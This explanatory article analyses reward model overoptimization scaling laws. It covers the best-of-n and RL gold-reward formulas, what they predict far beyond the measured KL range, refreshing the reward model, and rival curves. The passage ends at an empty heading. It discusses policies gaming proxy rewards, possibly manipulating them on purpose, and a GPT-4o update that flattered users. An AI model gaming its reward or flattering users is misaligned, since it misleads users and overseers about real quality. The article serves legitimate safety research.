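# What fitted gold-reward curves predict far beyond the KL range in which they were measured

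## Gold-reward curves and the experiments behind them

Reward model overoptimization is the loss of real quality that occurs when a language model is trained too hard to maximize an imperfect measure of quality. The measure is usually a reward model, a second network trained on human judgements to score the language model's answers. At first the answers improve as their scores rise, but past some point they get worse even though the scores keep rising.

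In *Lecture 9* of his course on post-training, Lambert distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task, whereas an overoptimized model earns higher scores even on new prompts, but those scores no longer reflect what users want. His example is an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which made the model endorse nearly anything a user told it. One of the rewards in that training run came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update did well in offline tests, but OpenAI rolled it back after three days.

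In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) tracked true quality as optimization went on and found that two short formulas describe its rise and fall. At KL distances a thousand times larger than the experiments reached, the formulas predict enormous losses. How seriously to take those predictions depends a good deal on what the experiments measured.

### Reward, distance and two ways to optimize

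A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. It learns from pairs of responses. For example, a person marks the better of two summaries of the same article, and training adjusts the model to give that summary the higher number. The model's output is called the proxy reward because it stands in for human judgement, which would cost too much to collect for every response. Gold reward is the score that counts as the truth in an experiment. If a proxy gives a long wrong answer 0.9 and a short right one 0.2, while the gold scores rank them in the opposite order, optimizing against the proxy will favour the long answer and gold reward will drop.

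The language model under optimization is the policy, and its state before optimization is the initial policy. Researchers measure how far the two have moved apart with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL:

KL = Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

Here π(y) is the probability that the optimized policy gives response y, π₀(y) is the probability under the initial policy, and the sum runs over all possible responses. With natural logarithms, the KL is measured in nats. OpenAI's April 2022 post *Measuring Goodhart's law* describes a simple special case. If the optimized policy samples from the initial policy until a response falls in a chosen set, the KL is minus the logarithm of the set's probability under the initial policy. For a set with a probability of 1 in 1,000, the KL is log 1,000, or 6.9 nats.

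Both formulas use the square root of KL, written d. For small changes to the policy, KL grows with the square of the change, so its root behaves more like an ordinary distance. It isn't strictly a distance, because KL from A to B generally differs from KL from B to A. The choice was also partly habit, since earlier work on reinforcement learning had used the same measure.

Best-of-n is the simplest way to optimize. Draw n responses, score them all with the proxy, keep the top one: sixteen drafts of an email, say, of which the user sees only the draft that the reward model likes best. The policy's weights never change. The KL of the result depends on n alone:

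KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The KL grows roughly with the logarithm of n because best-of-n approximately samples from the top 1/n of the distribution. It is about 5.9 nats at n = 1,000 and about 10 at n = 60,000. Each additional nat requires about 2.7 times as many samples, which is why OpenAI describes the method as suitable only for small amounts of optimization.

Reinforcement learning (RL) changes the policy itself. The 2022 experiments used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far the policy moves in each update. When the policy writes a summary that the reward model scores above what is usual for that prompt, PPO makes the words of that summary slightly more probable. After thousands of such updates, the policy can produce responses that the initial policy would practically never have produced.

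### The 2022 setup

Tracing a quality curve with human judges would take a very large number of comparisons, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model as the gold standard instead. It had 6 billion parameters and came from OpenAI's earlier InstructGPT project. For each pair of responses to the same prompt, the response with the higher gold score was always labelled as preferred, without the random disagreement that human raters show. The researchers held out 10% of the 100,000 synthetic comparisons for validation and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They dropped two even smaller proxies that did hardly better than chance at predicting the labels.

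The policy in most runs was a GPT-3-type model with 1.2 billion parameters, first fine-tuned on human demonstrations. It answered a broad mix of written instructions. The researchers then optimized it against a proxy reward model, using best-of-n or PPO, and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold reward model. They shifted the scores so that the initial policy averaged zero and scaled the gold scores to unit variance. A gold reward of 0.5 is thus half a standard deviation above the initial policy's average, and a negative value means optimization made the policy worse.

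Many RL setups also subtract a multiple of KL from the reward to hold the policy near its starting point. Gao and colleagues set this KL penalty to zero in all RL runs except one series that tested it. There, the penalty widened the gap between proxy and gold reward but left the relation between KL and gold reward unchanged. It worked like stopping the run early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

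In one example from the best-of-n runs, the prompt was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and a proxy with 12 million parameters selected the response.

| n | Answer kept | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 3 | a pipe | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| 10 | a sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | something for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
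| 100 to 1,000 | a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | a bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Proxy reward can only go up in such a list. Gold reward rises and falls, and the smooth curves appear only after averaging over many prompts. In the last row, the gold model scores the pothole above the sponge, which few people would do. Gold reward is itself the output of a trained network. The setup measures the damage from replacing that network with a small learned copy, but not any gap between the network and what people want. In *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, a forum post about the paper, first author leogao grants that this unmeasured gap plausibly contains most of the difficulty of giving an AI system the right objective. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) add in the conference version that the synthetic method gives only a lower bound on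 overoptimization, and that the underestimate probably worsens as the proxy nears the gold model in size.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated this design in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and best-of-n up to n = 8,192. That n corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8 nats, so the newest study's best-of-n measurements don't extend as far as those from 2022.

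### The two formulas

For best-of-n, the fitted curve is

gold reward = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning it is

gold reward = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β are fitted separately for each method and each proxy. In the best-of-n formula, α is the initial slope, meaning the gold reward gained per unit of d when the policy has hardly moved. The β term subtracts β for every nat of KL, since d² is the KL. In the RL formula, α is the gold reward at a KL of 1 nat, where log d is zero. The average gain per unit of d falls by β each time d grows by a factor of about 2.7.

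The logarithm makes the RL curve bend downward more slowly. When KL goes from 16 to 64 nats, d doubles from 4 to 8, and the α term doubles in both formulas. The β term grows fourfold for best-of-n and threefold for RL. Because the β term outgrows the α term in both formulas, gold reward peaks and then declines. The ratio of α to β determines the KL at which the peak occurs.

The RL formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, and Gao and colleagues write that it probably fails near the origin. They kept it because the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse. They found the formulas by trying out shapes on data and did not derive them from a theory of reward models, although they suspected that such a theory might lie behind them.

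The coefficients vary smoothly with the size of the proxy, roughly with the logarithm of its parameter count. Both α and β change in the best-of-n fits, but the RL fits use the same α for every proxy size, and only β changes, getting smaller as the proxy gets larger. RL runs against a 3-million-parameter proxy and a 3-billion-parameter proxy therefore have the same predicted gold reward at 1 nat and diverge at higher KL. More training data for the proxy also raises gold reward, once there are more than about 2,000 comparisons, but α and β show no similarly clear trend with the amount of data. Policy size had surprisingly little effect on where gold reward peaked. A 6-billion-parameter policy had less to gain than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL. This is weak evidence for a general rule because only two policy sizes were compared.

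*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the RL formula to methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, with no separate reward model. In place of gold reward, it uses the policy's win rate in comparisons judged by GPT-4. The formula fits those win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL.

### What α and β might stand for

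Gao and colleagues link the two coefficients to two of the ways a proxy can mislead, using Manheim and Garrabrant's (2018) taxonomy of Goodhart's law. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

The reading of α rests on noise. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward plus an independent random error. Picking responses with high proxy reward then picks partly for quality and partly for lucky errors. If both are normally distributed with mean zero, the expected gold reward of a response with proxy reward x is

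x · Var(gold) / ( Var(gold) + Var(error) )

With equal variances, half of every proxy gain is real: a response that scores 4 on the proxy is worth 2 on average. Noise of this kind taxes the gains at a constant rate. Proxy reward in the experiments rose roughly in a straight line with d, so the authors read the difference between the slope of that line and α as the size of the tax. (Proxy reward resisted a precise fit, so this works only approximately.)

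Noise that removes a constant fraction of a gain cannot turn it into a loss, yet the measured gold reward does fall. "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" correctly concludes that either the errors violate the equation's assumptions or something besides noise is involved. It considers the second more likely and suggests that β comes mostly from the proxy's failures outside its training distribution. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy learns to reward length. Optimization then produces answers longer than any in that data, and the proxy keeps rewarding extra length even where it no longer helps. If so, the decline of β with proxy size means that larger reward models score unfamiliar responses more accurately.

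On the same view, if a developer retrains the proxy on fresh comparisons k times along the way, the RL formula gives an extra gold reward of βd log k, assuming that α and β stay the same and that the distances add up. Fresh data fixes the β part of the problem but not the noise part. Gao and colleagues derived this result but did not test it.

None of the experiments separates the two possible causes of β, badly behaved noise and unfamiliar responses. A reader of the forum post objected that such effects should not separate so neatly into two terms, and leogao agreed in part, replying that noise that meets the stated assumptions can be split off cleanly but the rest is "a bit blurry". The cause matters for extrapolation because a β that came from badly behaved noise could imply a different limit from one that came from unfamiliar responses.

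### Why reinforcement learning uses more KL

The best-of-n and RL curves have similar shapes but very different scales. Lambert puts the KL of the RL runs at about ten times that of best-of-n. A KL of 10 nats is close to the end of the measured range for best-of-n but early in an RL run.

The difference comes from how each method moves away from the initial policy. Best-of-n always samples from that policy and only selects among the samples, so it stays close to it and its KL grows slowly, with log n. In RL, each update starts from the policy produced by the last one. If successive updates push in much the same direction, d grows in proportion to the number of steps and KL grows with the square of that number, which is roughly what Gao and colleagues saw in runs without a KL penalty. An RL update can also change features that affect neither reward model's score, such as a habit of phrasing,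 and these changes still add to KL. Conversely, a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal while adding very little KL.

For this reason, "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" advises against using KL to compare the amount of optimization across methods. In its plot of gold reward against proxy reward, the two methods looked much more alike, though RL began with a larger gap between the scores and reached a higher peak gold reward. A statement such as "gold reward has collapsed by 100 nats" therefore means little unless it specifies the optimizer.

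### What the authors wrote about the limit

Two remarks in the 2022 paper concern the far end of the curve. The first comes with the reading of β: the authors write that in the limit of optimization this term results in "an unbounded loss of utility". As algebra this is correct, since both formulas go to minus infinity as d grows. As a claim about language models it rests entirely on the formulas, because no run went anywhere near such a limit. (One experiment did check the best-of-n formula at somewhat larger KL than the data behind it, from 6 nats out to 10.)

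The second remark limits the first. Gao and colleagues "advise caution" in using their results for extrapolation because they thought the formulas might no longer hold once policies are capable enough to manipulate the proxy on purpose, which their models were too weak to do. This concern has little to do with how well the formulas fit the data. Both remarks are in the 2022 preprint. The conference version omits them but still lists deliberate manipulation among the things that could cause abrupt changes and break the trends.

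One of three possibilities at very large KL is that gold reward falls without limit, as the fitted formulas predict. The paper notes a resemblance to a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in which optimizing a proxy that ignores some of what matters leads, under certain conditions, to unlimited loss, regardless of the optimization method.

Gold reward might instead level off. A win rate cannot drop below zero, so the RL formula must fail at some distance for the direct alignment methods. A policy that has settled on one fixed response per prompt also has a fixed gold reward. Aouad and colleagues prove that, in their model, a fixed number of preference comparisons caps the gain from optimization however much KL the policy uses. Their bound does not limit how far gold reward can fall.

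Gold reward might also return to zero, the level of the initial policy. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this can happen when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially with its size. If the errors are also independent of true quality, and their tail is sufficiently heavier than that of quality, the highest proxy scores come almost entirely from huge errors. The responses with those scores then have the same average quality as the initial policy's responses.

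## What the two formulas predict at ten to a thousand times the peak KL

Of these three outcomes, the two published formulas allow only the fall without limit. Simple algebra on them shows where the fall begins and how steep it gets. Gao and colleagues printed only two of these results, a caption about the best-of-n peak and a formula for refreshed reward models.

### Peak, height and return to zero

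At the peak, the slope of the curve is zero. The best-of-n formula, αd − βd², has slope α − 2βd, so its peak is at

d = α/2β

and the peak KL is the square of that, α²/4β². Putting this d back into the formula gives a height of α²/4β. Gold reward returns to zero at d = α/β. That is twice the d of the peak and therefore four times the peak KL. At that point the policy is on average no better than the initial policy.

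With made-up values of α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, gold reward peaks at d = 2, a KL of 4 nats, where it is 0.8 standard deviations above the initial policy's average. It falls back to that average at 16 nats.

The 2022 paper by Gao and colleagues mislabels a chart of maximum best-of-n gold scores. The caption gives the expression α/2β, which is the location of the maximum, not its size. In the same example, α/2β is 2, while the highest gold reward is 0.8. The conference version has the same caption.

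The RL formula, αd − βd log d, has slope α − β − β log d, which is zero at

d = exp(α/β − 1)

At that d, the bracket α − β log d equals β, so the peak gold reward is βd. Gold reward returns to zero when log d = α/β, where d is e times its value at the peak and KL is e², or about 7.4, times the peak KL. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, which are again made-up values, gold reward peaks at 0.9 when KL is 20 nats and returns to zero at 148 nats.

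The RL peak depends much more strongly on the coefficients than the best-of-n peak does, because of the exponential. If β falls by a fifth in both examples, from 0.2 to 0.16, the best-of-n peak moves from 4 nats to 6.25, but the RL peak moves from 20 nats to 70. Since β shrinks as the proxy gets larger, the RL formula predicts that a modest improvement in the proxy moves the peak to a much higher KL. A modest error in the fitted β also misplaces the predicted peak by a wide margin.

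### The same shape for every proxy

Now let x be KL divided by the peak KL, and measure gold reward in multiples of the peak height. The coefficients cancel, which leaves

best-of-n: 2√x − x

RL: √x (1 − ½ log x)

Every best-of-n curve has the first shape and every RL curve has the second, whichever proxy is used, because α and β only set the scale of the axes. The table gives values computed from these two expressions.

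| KL as a multiple of the peak KL | Best-of-n, in peak heights | RL, in peak heights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.61 |
| 7.4 | −2.0 | 0 |
| 10 | −3.7 | −0.48 |
| 100 | −80 | −13 |
| 1,000 | −937 | −78 |

Close to the peak, the two columns are hard to tell apart. At twice the peak KL, both methods keep more than four fifths of their gain. At a hundred times the peak KL, the predicted best-of-n loss is six times the RL loss, and at a thousand times it is twelve times as large. (A row compares the methods at the same multiple, not at the same KL, since RL usually peaks at a much higher KL.)

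In the made-up best-of-n example, 100 times the peak KL is 400 nats, where the predicted gold reward is 64 standard deviations below the initial policy's average. In the RL example, it is 12 standard deviations below at 2,000 nats. Whether any response could score that low depends on the range of the gold model's scores, which the formulas don't include. If proxy reward kept rising in proportion to d, it would meanwhile be about ten times its value at the peak KL.

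Because the curves have a common shape, a proxy that permits a larger gain also has a larger predicted loss at any given multiple of its peak KL far past the peak. In the RL example, lowering β from 0.2 to 0.16 raises the peak gold reward from 0.9 to 1.3. At 2,000 nats, the predicted gold reward is −4.9 for the better proxy and −11.7 for the original. But at 7,000 nats, which is 100 times the better proxy's own peak KL, its predicted gold reward is −17, because the loss at that multiple is always 13 times the height of the peak.

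### How the curves fall in the limit

For large x, the −x term dominates the best-of-n expression, so gold reward falls linearly with KL. In the original units, each further nat lowers gold reward by close to β. The RL expression falls more slowly, in proportion to √KL · log KL. If KL doubles far past the peak, the loss roughly doubles for best-of-n and grows by a factor of somewhat more than 1.4 for RL.

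Plotted against KL on a linear axis, the RL curve falls fastest where it crosses zero, then gradually flattens. Raising KL by one more peak KL lowers the predicted gold reward by about 0.18 peak heights at the crossing, 0.12 at 100 times the peak KL and 0.05 at 1,000 times. The curve has no floor, because these decreases shrink too slowly for their sum to stay finite, but the flattening makes it easy to misread as levelling off. On the square-root axis that Gao and colleagues use in their plots, the same curve keeps getting steeper after the peak.

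Neither formula can produce a plateau, whatever its coefficients. If β is above zero, predicted gold reward peaks once and then falls forever, and if β is zero and α is positive, it rises forever. If actual gold reward levels off past the measured points, fitting either formula to those points cannot reveal it.

In the 2022 paper, Gao and colleagues also tried and rejected a power law for RL, d(α − βd^γ), which connects the two formulas. At γ = 1 it is the best-of-n formula, and as γ shrinks towards zero it approaches the RL formula, with suitably rescaled coefficients. They found that the best fits had small values of γ and preferred the RL formula, which has one coefficient fewer. The choice makes little difference near the peak but a large one further out. With γ = 0.1, the value at twice the peak KL is 0.92 peak heights, which matches the table to two decimals. At 1,000 times the peak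 KL, it is −99, compared with −78 for the RL formula.

A plateau does appear in the work of Aouad and colleagues. Their ceiling on the gain in gold reward is

σ √( 2 · min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

where σ is the standard deviation of gold reward across responses, K is the KL budget, M is the number of preference comparisons and p is the share of all responses that a given prompt makes relevant. The ceiling rises with √K until K reaches the logarithm and is flat from there on. For 300,000 comparisons, the largest dataset in their experiments, and p = 1, the most generous value, it goes flat at 13.3 nats and 5.2σ.

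However, this is a poor rival forecast for an overoptimized policy. K is an upper limit, and a policy may stay below it. In the construction used to show that the ceiling can be reached up to a constant factor, the proxy reward of a response equals its expected gold reward given the comparisons. Optimizing such a proxy cannot lower gold reward on average, so the construction leaves out the failure that β describes. The experiments mainly tested how the peak grows with M, not what happens when a policy is optimized well past the peak.

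For direct alignment methods, the RL formula as written in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, with no constant added, reaches zero at 7.4 times the peak KL and predicts negative win rates after that. Win rates cannot be negative, so the table's values at 10, 100 and 1,000 times the peak KL are impossible for these methods.

### What those KL values cost in samples and steps

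For best-of-n, the expression for KL can be turned around to give the number of samples. When n is large, KL is close to log n − 1, so

n ≈ exp(KL + 1)

Reaching a KL of 10 nats takes 60,000 samples per prompt, and reaching 100 nats takes about 10⁴⁴. A data centre generating a billion responses a second would need roughly 10²⁷ years to draw that many for one prompt.

Even these numbers are minimums, because the KL expression is in general only an upper bound, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) showed in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*. OpenAI's post gives the expression as exact for distributions in which no single response has a probability above zero, a condition no language model strictly meets. If the initial policy gives just two possible answers to a prompt, each half the time, the KL of best-of-n cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, however many samples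 it draws, because further samples only repeat those two answers.

Reweighting the samples instead of picking one does not help either. Aouad and colleagues also tested a policy that weights each of 8,192 sampled responses exponentially by its proxy reward. The KL measured on that pool cannot exceed log 8,192, or about 9 nats, which it would reach if all the weight went to a single response.

Reaching very high KL takes far less compute with RL than with best-of-n. If KL keeps growing with the square of the number of steps, as it roughly did in the 2022 runs without a KL penalty, reaching a hundred times the peak KL takes only ten times as many steps as reaching the peak. The next table extends the best-of-n example, which peaks at 4 nats, and adds a hypothetical RL run that peaks at step 1,000.

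| KL as a multiple of the peak KL | Best-of-n samples per prompt | RL steps if KL grows with the square of steps | RL steps if KL grows in proportion to steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 6 × 10¹⁷ | 3,200 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 10¹⁷⁴ | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁷³⁸ | 32,000 | 1,000,000 |

The best-of-n column rules out any direct test. The 2022 experiment that went to 10 nats would have covered ten times the peak KL only on a curve that peaked at 1 nat. For RL, the formula becomes a prediction that anyone with a long training run could check. Let s be the number of steps divided by the number at the peak. If d keeps growing in proportion to the steps, gold reward in peak heights is

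s (1 − log s)

If a run's gold reward peaks at step 1,000, it should fall back to the initial policy's level by about step 2,700. At step 10,000 it should be below that level by 13 times the gain it had at the peak.

KL does not always grow at that rate, however. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports that KL grew about linearly during reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) with Pythia models of 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. With a well-tuned KL penalty, it rose at first and then grew only slowly. One plausible reason for the linear growth is that the updates pushed in less similar directions, since KL, rather than d, adds up across updates in unrelated directions. If its KL grew linearly, the imaginary run would return to zero at step 7,400 instead of 2,700.

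Other settings also change how much KL a run accumulates per step. Gao and colleagues note that PPO's limit on each update makes KL from the initial policy grow much more slowly. With their larger KL penalties, KL settled at a fixed value, and such a run never reaches the far end of the curve. Their 6-billion-parameter policy also used less KL than the 1.2-billion-parameter one over the same number of steps.

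The peak KL has to be measured separately for each policy. The two policy sizes in the 2022 experiments peaked at almost the same KL, but in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model was severely overoptimized at KL values where the smaller and larger models were not. A KL of 200 nats could be ten times the peak KL for one model and below the peak for another.

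### Refreshing the reward model

All of this assumes one fixed proxy. When Gao and colleagues derived the extra βd log k for refreshing the proxy with new comparisons, they split the run into k rounds that each cover a distance d/k. One round earns (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and k rounds together earn

d (α − β log d + β log k)

α is larger by β log k than with a single proxy, so the peak occurs at k times the d, and hence k² times the KL, and is k times as high. Each round stops at its own peak and the next starts from there with a fresh proxy, so k equal increases in d and in gold reward add up.

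At 100 times the original peak KL, a run that uses one proxy throughout is predicted to end with gold reward 13 peak heights below zero. With two rounds, gold reward ends 6.1 peak heights below zero, with four rounds it ends just above zero, and with ten rounds it ends 10 peak heights above zero.

The gain from refreshing cannot continue indefinitely, because at a fixed d the term β log k grows without limit, and enough refreshes would give an arbitrarily high gold reward without moving the policy any further. This happens because the RL formula has infinite slope at d = 0. Very short rounds use only the steep initial part of the curve, where Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail. They state that the result can hold only up to some maximum k, which they did not determine. The same sum applied to the best-of-n formula gives d(α − βd/k), which never exceeds αd, so refreshing can at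 most remove the β term.

The k-fold rise in the height of the peak depends on the assumption that α and β stay the same from round to round. It does not depend on the infinite slope, since any curve with a peak, repeated k times, gives k times the height. The ceiling from Aouad and colleagues suggests a much slower rise. With 90,000 comparisons per round and p = 1, it is 4.9σ after one round and 5.4σ after ten, a gain of 9% where the formula gives a factor of ten. The comparison is loose because their theorem assumes that the pairs are chosen without any knowledge of the rewards, while refreshing chooses them using a policy shaped by earlier comparisons.

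Adding up the distances is also doubtful. A commenter on the forum post about the paper objected that KL behaves like a distance only for small changes, and leogao replied that it didn't particularly need to be one. That is a fair answer for measuring a single run, but the refresh formula works only if distances add. If successive proxies pushed the policy in unrelated directions, KL would add up instead of d, and the peak KL would grow by a factor of k, not k².

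Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy, proxies of 70 and 160 million parameters and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In the first round, gold reward fell below zero once KL passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, the versions that restarted from the initial policy each round kept gold reward positive even at high KL. The best of them trained each new proxy on the comparisons from all rounds so far. Most methods gained little after the third round.

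Restarting each round at d = 0 breaks the formula's assumption about distance. The gains in those runs came from better proxies, which change the coefficients that the formula holds fixed. Continuing each round from the previous round's policy matches the formula most closely, but it performed worst. Its average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds, which Wolf and colleagues attribute to the policy's loss of randomness over the long optimization.

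This result counts against the optimistic reading of the formula but doesn't refute the formula. Under the formula, a round that continues past the point where its gain returns to zero contributes a loss, and these losses add up over k rounds. Wolf and colleagues trained every round for 6,000 steps instead of stopping it near its peak, so they didn't test the schedule for which the formula predicts the largest gain.

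## How well the measured points determine the far end of the curve

A prediction far outside the data can fail because the fitted coefficients are slightly off or because the formula has the wrong shape. For the gold-reward curves, a wrong shape is by far the bigger risk.

The RL example with α = 0.5 and β = 0.2 shows why. Its gold reward peaks at 20 nats, and the formula puts it 12 standard deviations below the initial policy's average at 2,000 nats. Dividing the formula by d gives α − β log d, which is a straight line in log d, so fitting the formula amounts to fitting a line. Suppose that α is known exactly and that β is estimated from a single measurement at 40 nats, which is off by 0.05 standard deviations. This error changes β by 0.004 and the prediction at 2,000 nats by 0.7 standard deviations, or 6%. If the true curve instead settles at zero somewhere past 40 nats, the prediction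 is off by the full 12 standard deviations.

### The advance prediction for best-of-n

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, a KL of 5.9 nats. They then ran a larger experiment with n up to 60,000, or 10 nats, and compared the new points with the curve fitted to the old ones. They call this "a true advance prediction", which is fair because they chose the formula before the new points existed. They judge the predictions accurate, but they show the match in a plot and do not quantify the error.

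The new stretch is short. It extends KL by a factor of 1.7 and d by a factor of only 1.3. How much it tests depends on where a curve peaks, because a wrong formula shows up mainly in the decline. To see this, take an invented rival to the best-of-n formula:

gold reward = a · d · exp(−d²/2c²)

The alternative formula has two coefficients, a and c, and peaks at d = c. It bends as sharply as the best-of-n formula around the peak, but then falls back to zero and stays there. The table compares the two curves at 10 nats when they are matched at the peak, for four assumed values of the peak KL. Values are given in multiples of the peak height.

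| Assumed peak KL | 10 nats as a multiple of the peak KL | Best-of-n formula | Rival curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 nat | 10 | −3.7 | 0.04 |
| 2 nats | 5 | −0.53 | 0.30 |
| 4 nats | 2.5 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| 8 nats | 1.25 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The test was demanding for any proxy whose curve peaked at 1 or 2 nats, since a formula with the wrong decline would have produced large errors there. For a proxy whose curve peaked at 8 nats, it checked almost nothing past the peak. Even the top row stops at ten times the peak KL, where the predicted loss is less than a twentieth of the predicted loss at a hundred times the peak KL.

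The best-of-n points are also less independent than they look, because Gao and colleagues calculated them all from one large pool of responses per prompt. For each smaller n, they averaged the result over all subsets of that size. With a pool of four responses and n = 2, for example, there are six possible pairs. The response with the highest proxy reward is selected from three of them, the second-highest from two and the third-highest from one, so their gold rewards enter the average with weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6.

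This uses the samples efficiently, but neighbouring points on the curve share most of their responses, so a smooth run of points is weak evidence that the errors are small. At the largest n, the only subset is the whole pool, so each prompt contributes a single response. The measurements are therefore noisiest at the end of the curve that matters most for extrapolation.

### The weaker test for reinforcement learning

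For RL, Gao and colleagues fitted α and β to the low-KL part of their runs and then extended the curves over the high-KL part, which they had held back from the fit. Unlike in the best-of-n test, the held-back points had already helped them choose the formula. They chose it by experimenting with the curves in the paper, partly because the alternatives extrapolated worse. A good match with those points is therefore not independent support for the formula. The paper claims an advance prediction only for best-of-n.

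The RL test shows only that, given the formula, the early part of a run is enough to fix the coefficients for the rest of the measured range. This is useful for deciding when to stop a run, but it doesn't check what happens after the last measurement.

Because the proxy sizes share one α, each additional size adds only one coefficient. The formula is therefore less likely to fit all the curves by luck, which counts in its favour.

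Whether the same formula holds elsewhere is less certain. Gao and colleagues report "visually similar results" in the environment of WebGPT, an OpenAI project on answering questions with a web browser, but give no fitted coefficients. They also mostly used default PPO settings and acknowledge that other settings could produce different trends.

### The formulas that lost

The appendix to the 2022 paper describes two alternatives to the RL formula, because Gao and colleagues wanted a finite slope at d = 0, which the RL formula lacks. In the example with α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, the average gain per unit of d rises from 0.5 at a KL of 1 nat to 1.4 at 0.0001 nats. The formula is therefore wrong near d = 0, even though it fits well in the middle of its range.

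The first alternative repairs this by adding 1 inside the logarithm:

gold reward = d(α − β log(1 + d))

Its slope at the origin is α. Gao and colleagues found that it extrapolated substantially worse than the RL formula. This is surprising at first, because with the same α and β the two formulas never differ by more than β, however large d gets.

The predictions diverge when each formula is fitted separately to the same early points. If the RL example is taken as the truth and the alternative is fitted to match it exactly at 4 and 20 nats, the alternative's coefficients are α = 0.66 and β = 0.27. Between those two points the curves differ by at most 0.013 standard deviations. At 148 nats, where the RL curve returns to zero, the alternative is at −0.43, and at 2,000 nats it is at about −16 instead of −12. A small change near the origin has altered the prediction at 2,000 nats by 40%.

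Replacing the 1 with a fitted number would allow anything between the two formulas, but Gao and colleagues did not want a third coefficient. They raised the same objection to their other alternative, the power law:

gold reward = d(α − βd^γ)

This is the family that runs from the best-of-n formula at γ = 1 to the RL formula at small γ. The second link holds because d^γ is then close to 1 + γ log d, which gives

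d( (α − β) − βγ log d )

This is the RL formula with α − β in place of α and βγ in place of β.

Within this family, γ determines how fast gold reward falls at the far end, where the loss grows like d^(1+γ). But the estimate of γ depends mainly on how sharply the measured curve bends around its peak. When d and gold reward are both rescaled to equal 1 at the peak, the curvature there is −(1 + γ), so a best-of-n curve bends twice as sharply as an RL curve. A small error in estimating the bend therefore affects the whole predicted decline. Curves with γ = 0.1 and γ = 0.5 differ by only 0.04 peak heights at twice the peak KL, but at a hundred times the peak KL they are 16 and 33 peak heights below zero.

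All of these candidates eventually fall without limit. This includes the power law with γ between −1 and 0, which also has a single peak if α and β are both negative, and then eventually falls in proportion to d. Gao and colleagues compared formulas that decline at different speeds and report none that levels off, so their ranking gives no evidence on whether the decline ever stops.

### Two curves that agree around the peak

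A second invented rival, this time to the RL formula, shows how little the region around the peak can settle. It is

gold reward = a · d · exp(−d/c)

and it has the finite slope at the origin that Gao and colleagues were looking for, without a third coefficient. Let u be d divided by its value at the peak, and measure gold reward in peak heights. The RL formula and the rival then become

RL formula: u(1 − ln u)

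rival: u · exp(1 − u)

Both curves equal 1 at u = 1, with zero slope and a curvature of −1 there. From u = 0.5 to u = 1.5, they differ by less than 0.03 of the peak height. Since KL is d squared, that range runs from 0.25 to 2.25 times the KL at the peak.

| KL as a multiple of the peak KL | u | RL formula | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.25 | 1.5 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
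| 4 | 2 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| 7.4 | 2.7 | 0 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 3.2 | −0.48 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 10 | −13 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 32 | −78 | 0 |

At a hundred times the peak KL, one curve predicts a loss of 13 times the original gain and the other predicts a policy as good as the initial one.

Extending a run further past its peak would distinguish between them with far fewer responses than collecting more data around the peak. If the peak height is 0.9 standard deviations, the gap is about 0.016 at 2.25 times the peak KL and 0.11 at four times. Gold scores have a standard deviation of 1 for the initial policy, and if the same holds for the optimized policy, an average over N responses has a standard error of 1/√N. Shrinking that error to half the gap would take about 15,000 responses at 2.25 times the peak KL and about 330 at four times.

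The rival curve is not especially likely to describe real runs. It returns to zero, much like the outcome Kwa and colleagues derived for heavy-tailed errors, but it can never go below zero. Gold reward did fall below zero in the first round of the runs by Wolf and colleagues, so the curve is wrong for such a run.

The RL formula could still be wrong. A third curve could follow it until gold reward fell to one peak height below zero, or fifty peak heights, and then level off. If the levelling began after the last measured point, this curve would pass every test that the RL formula has passed. Ruling it out would require either a longer run or a reason from outside the data why gold reward should not have a floor.

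### An extrapolation that failed

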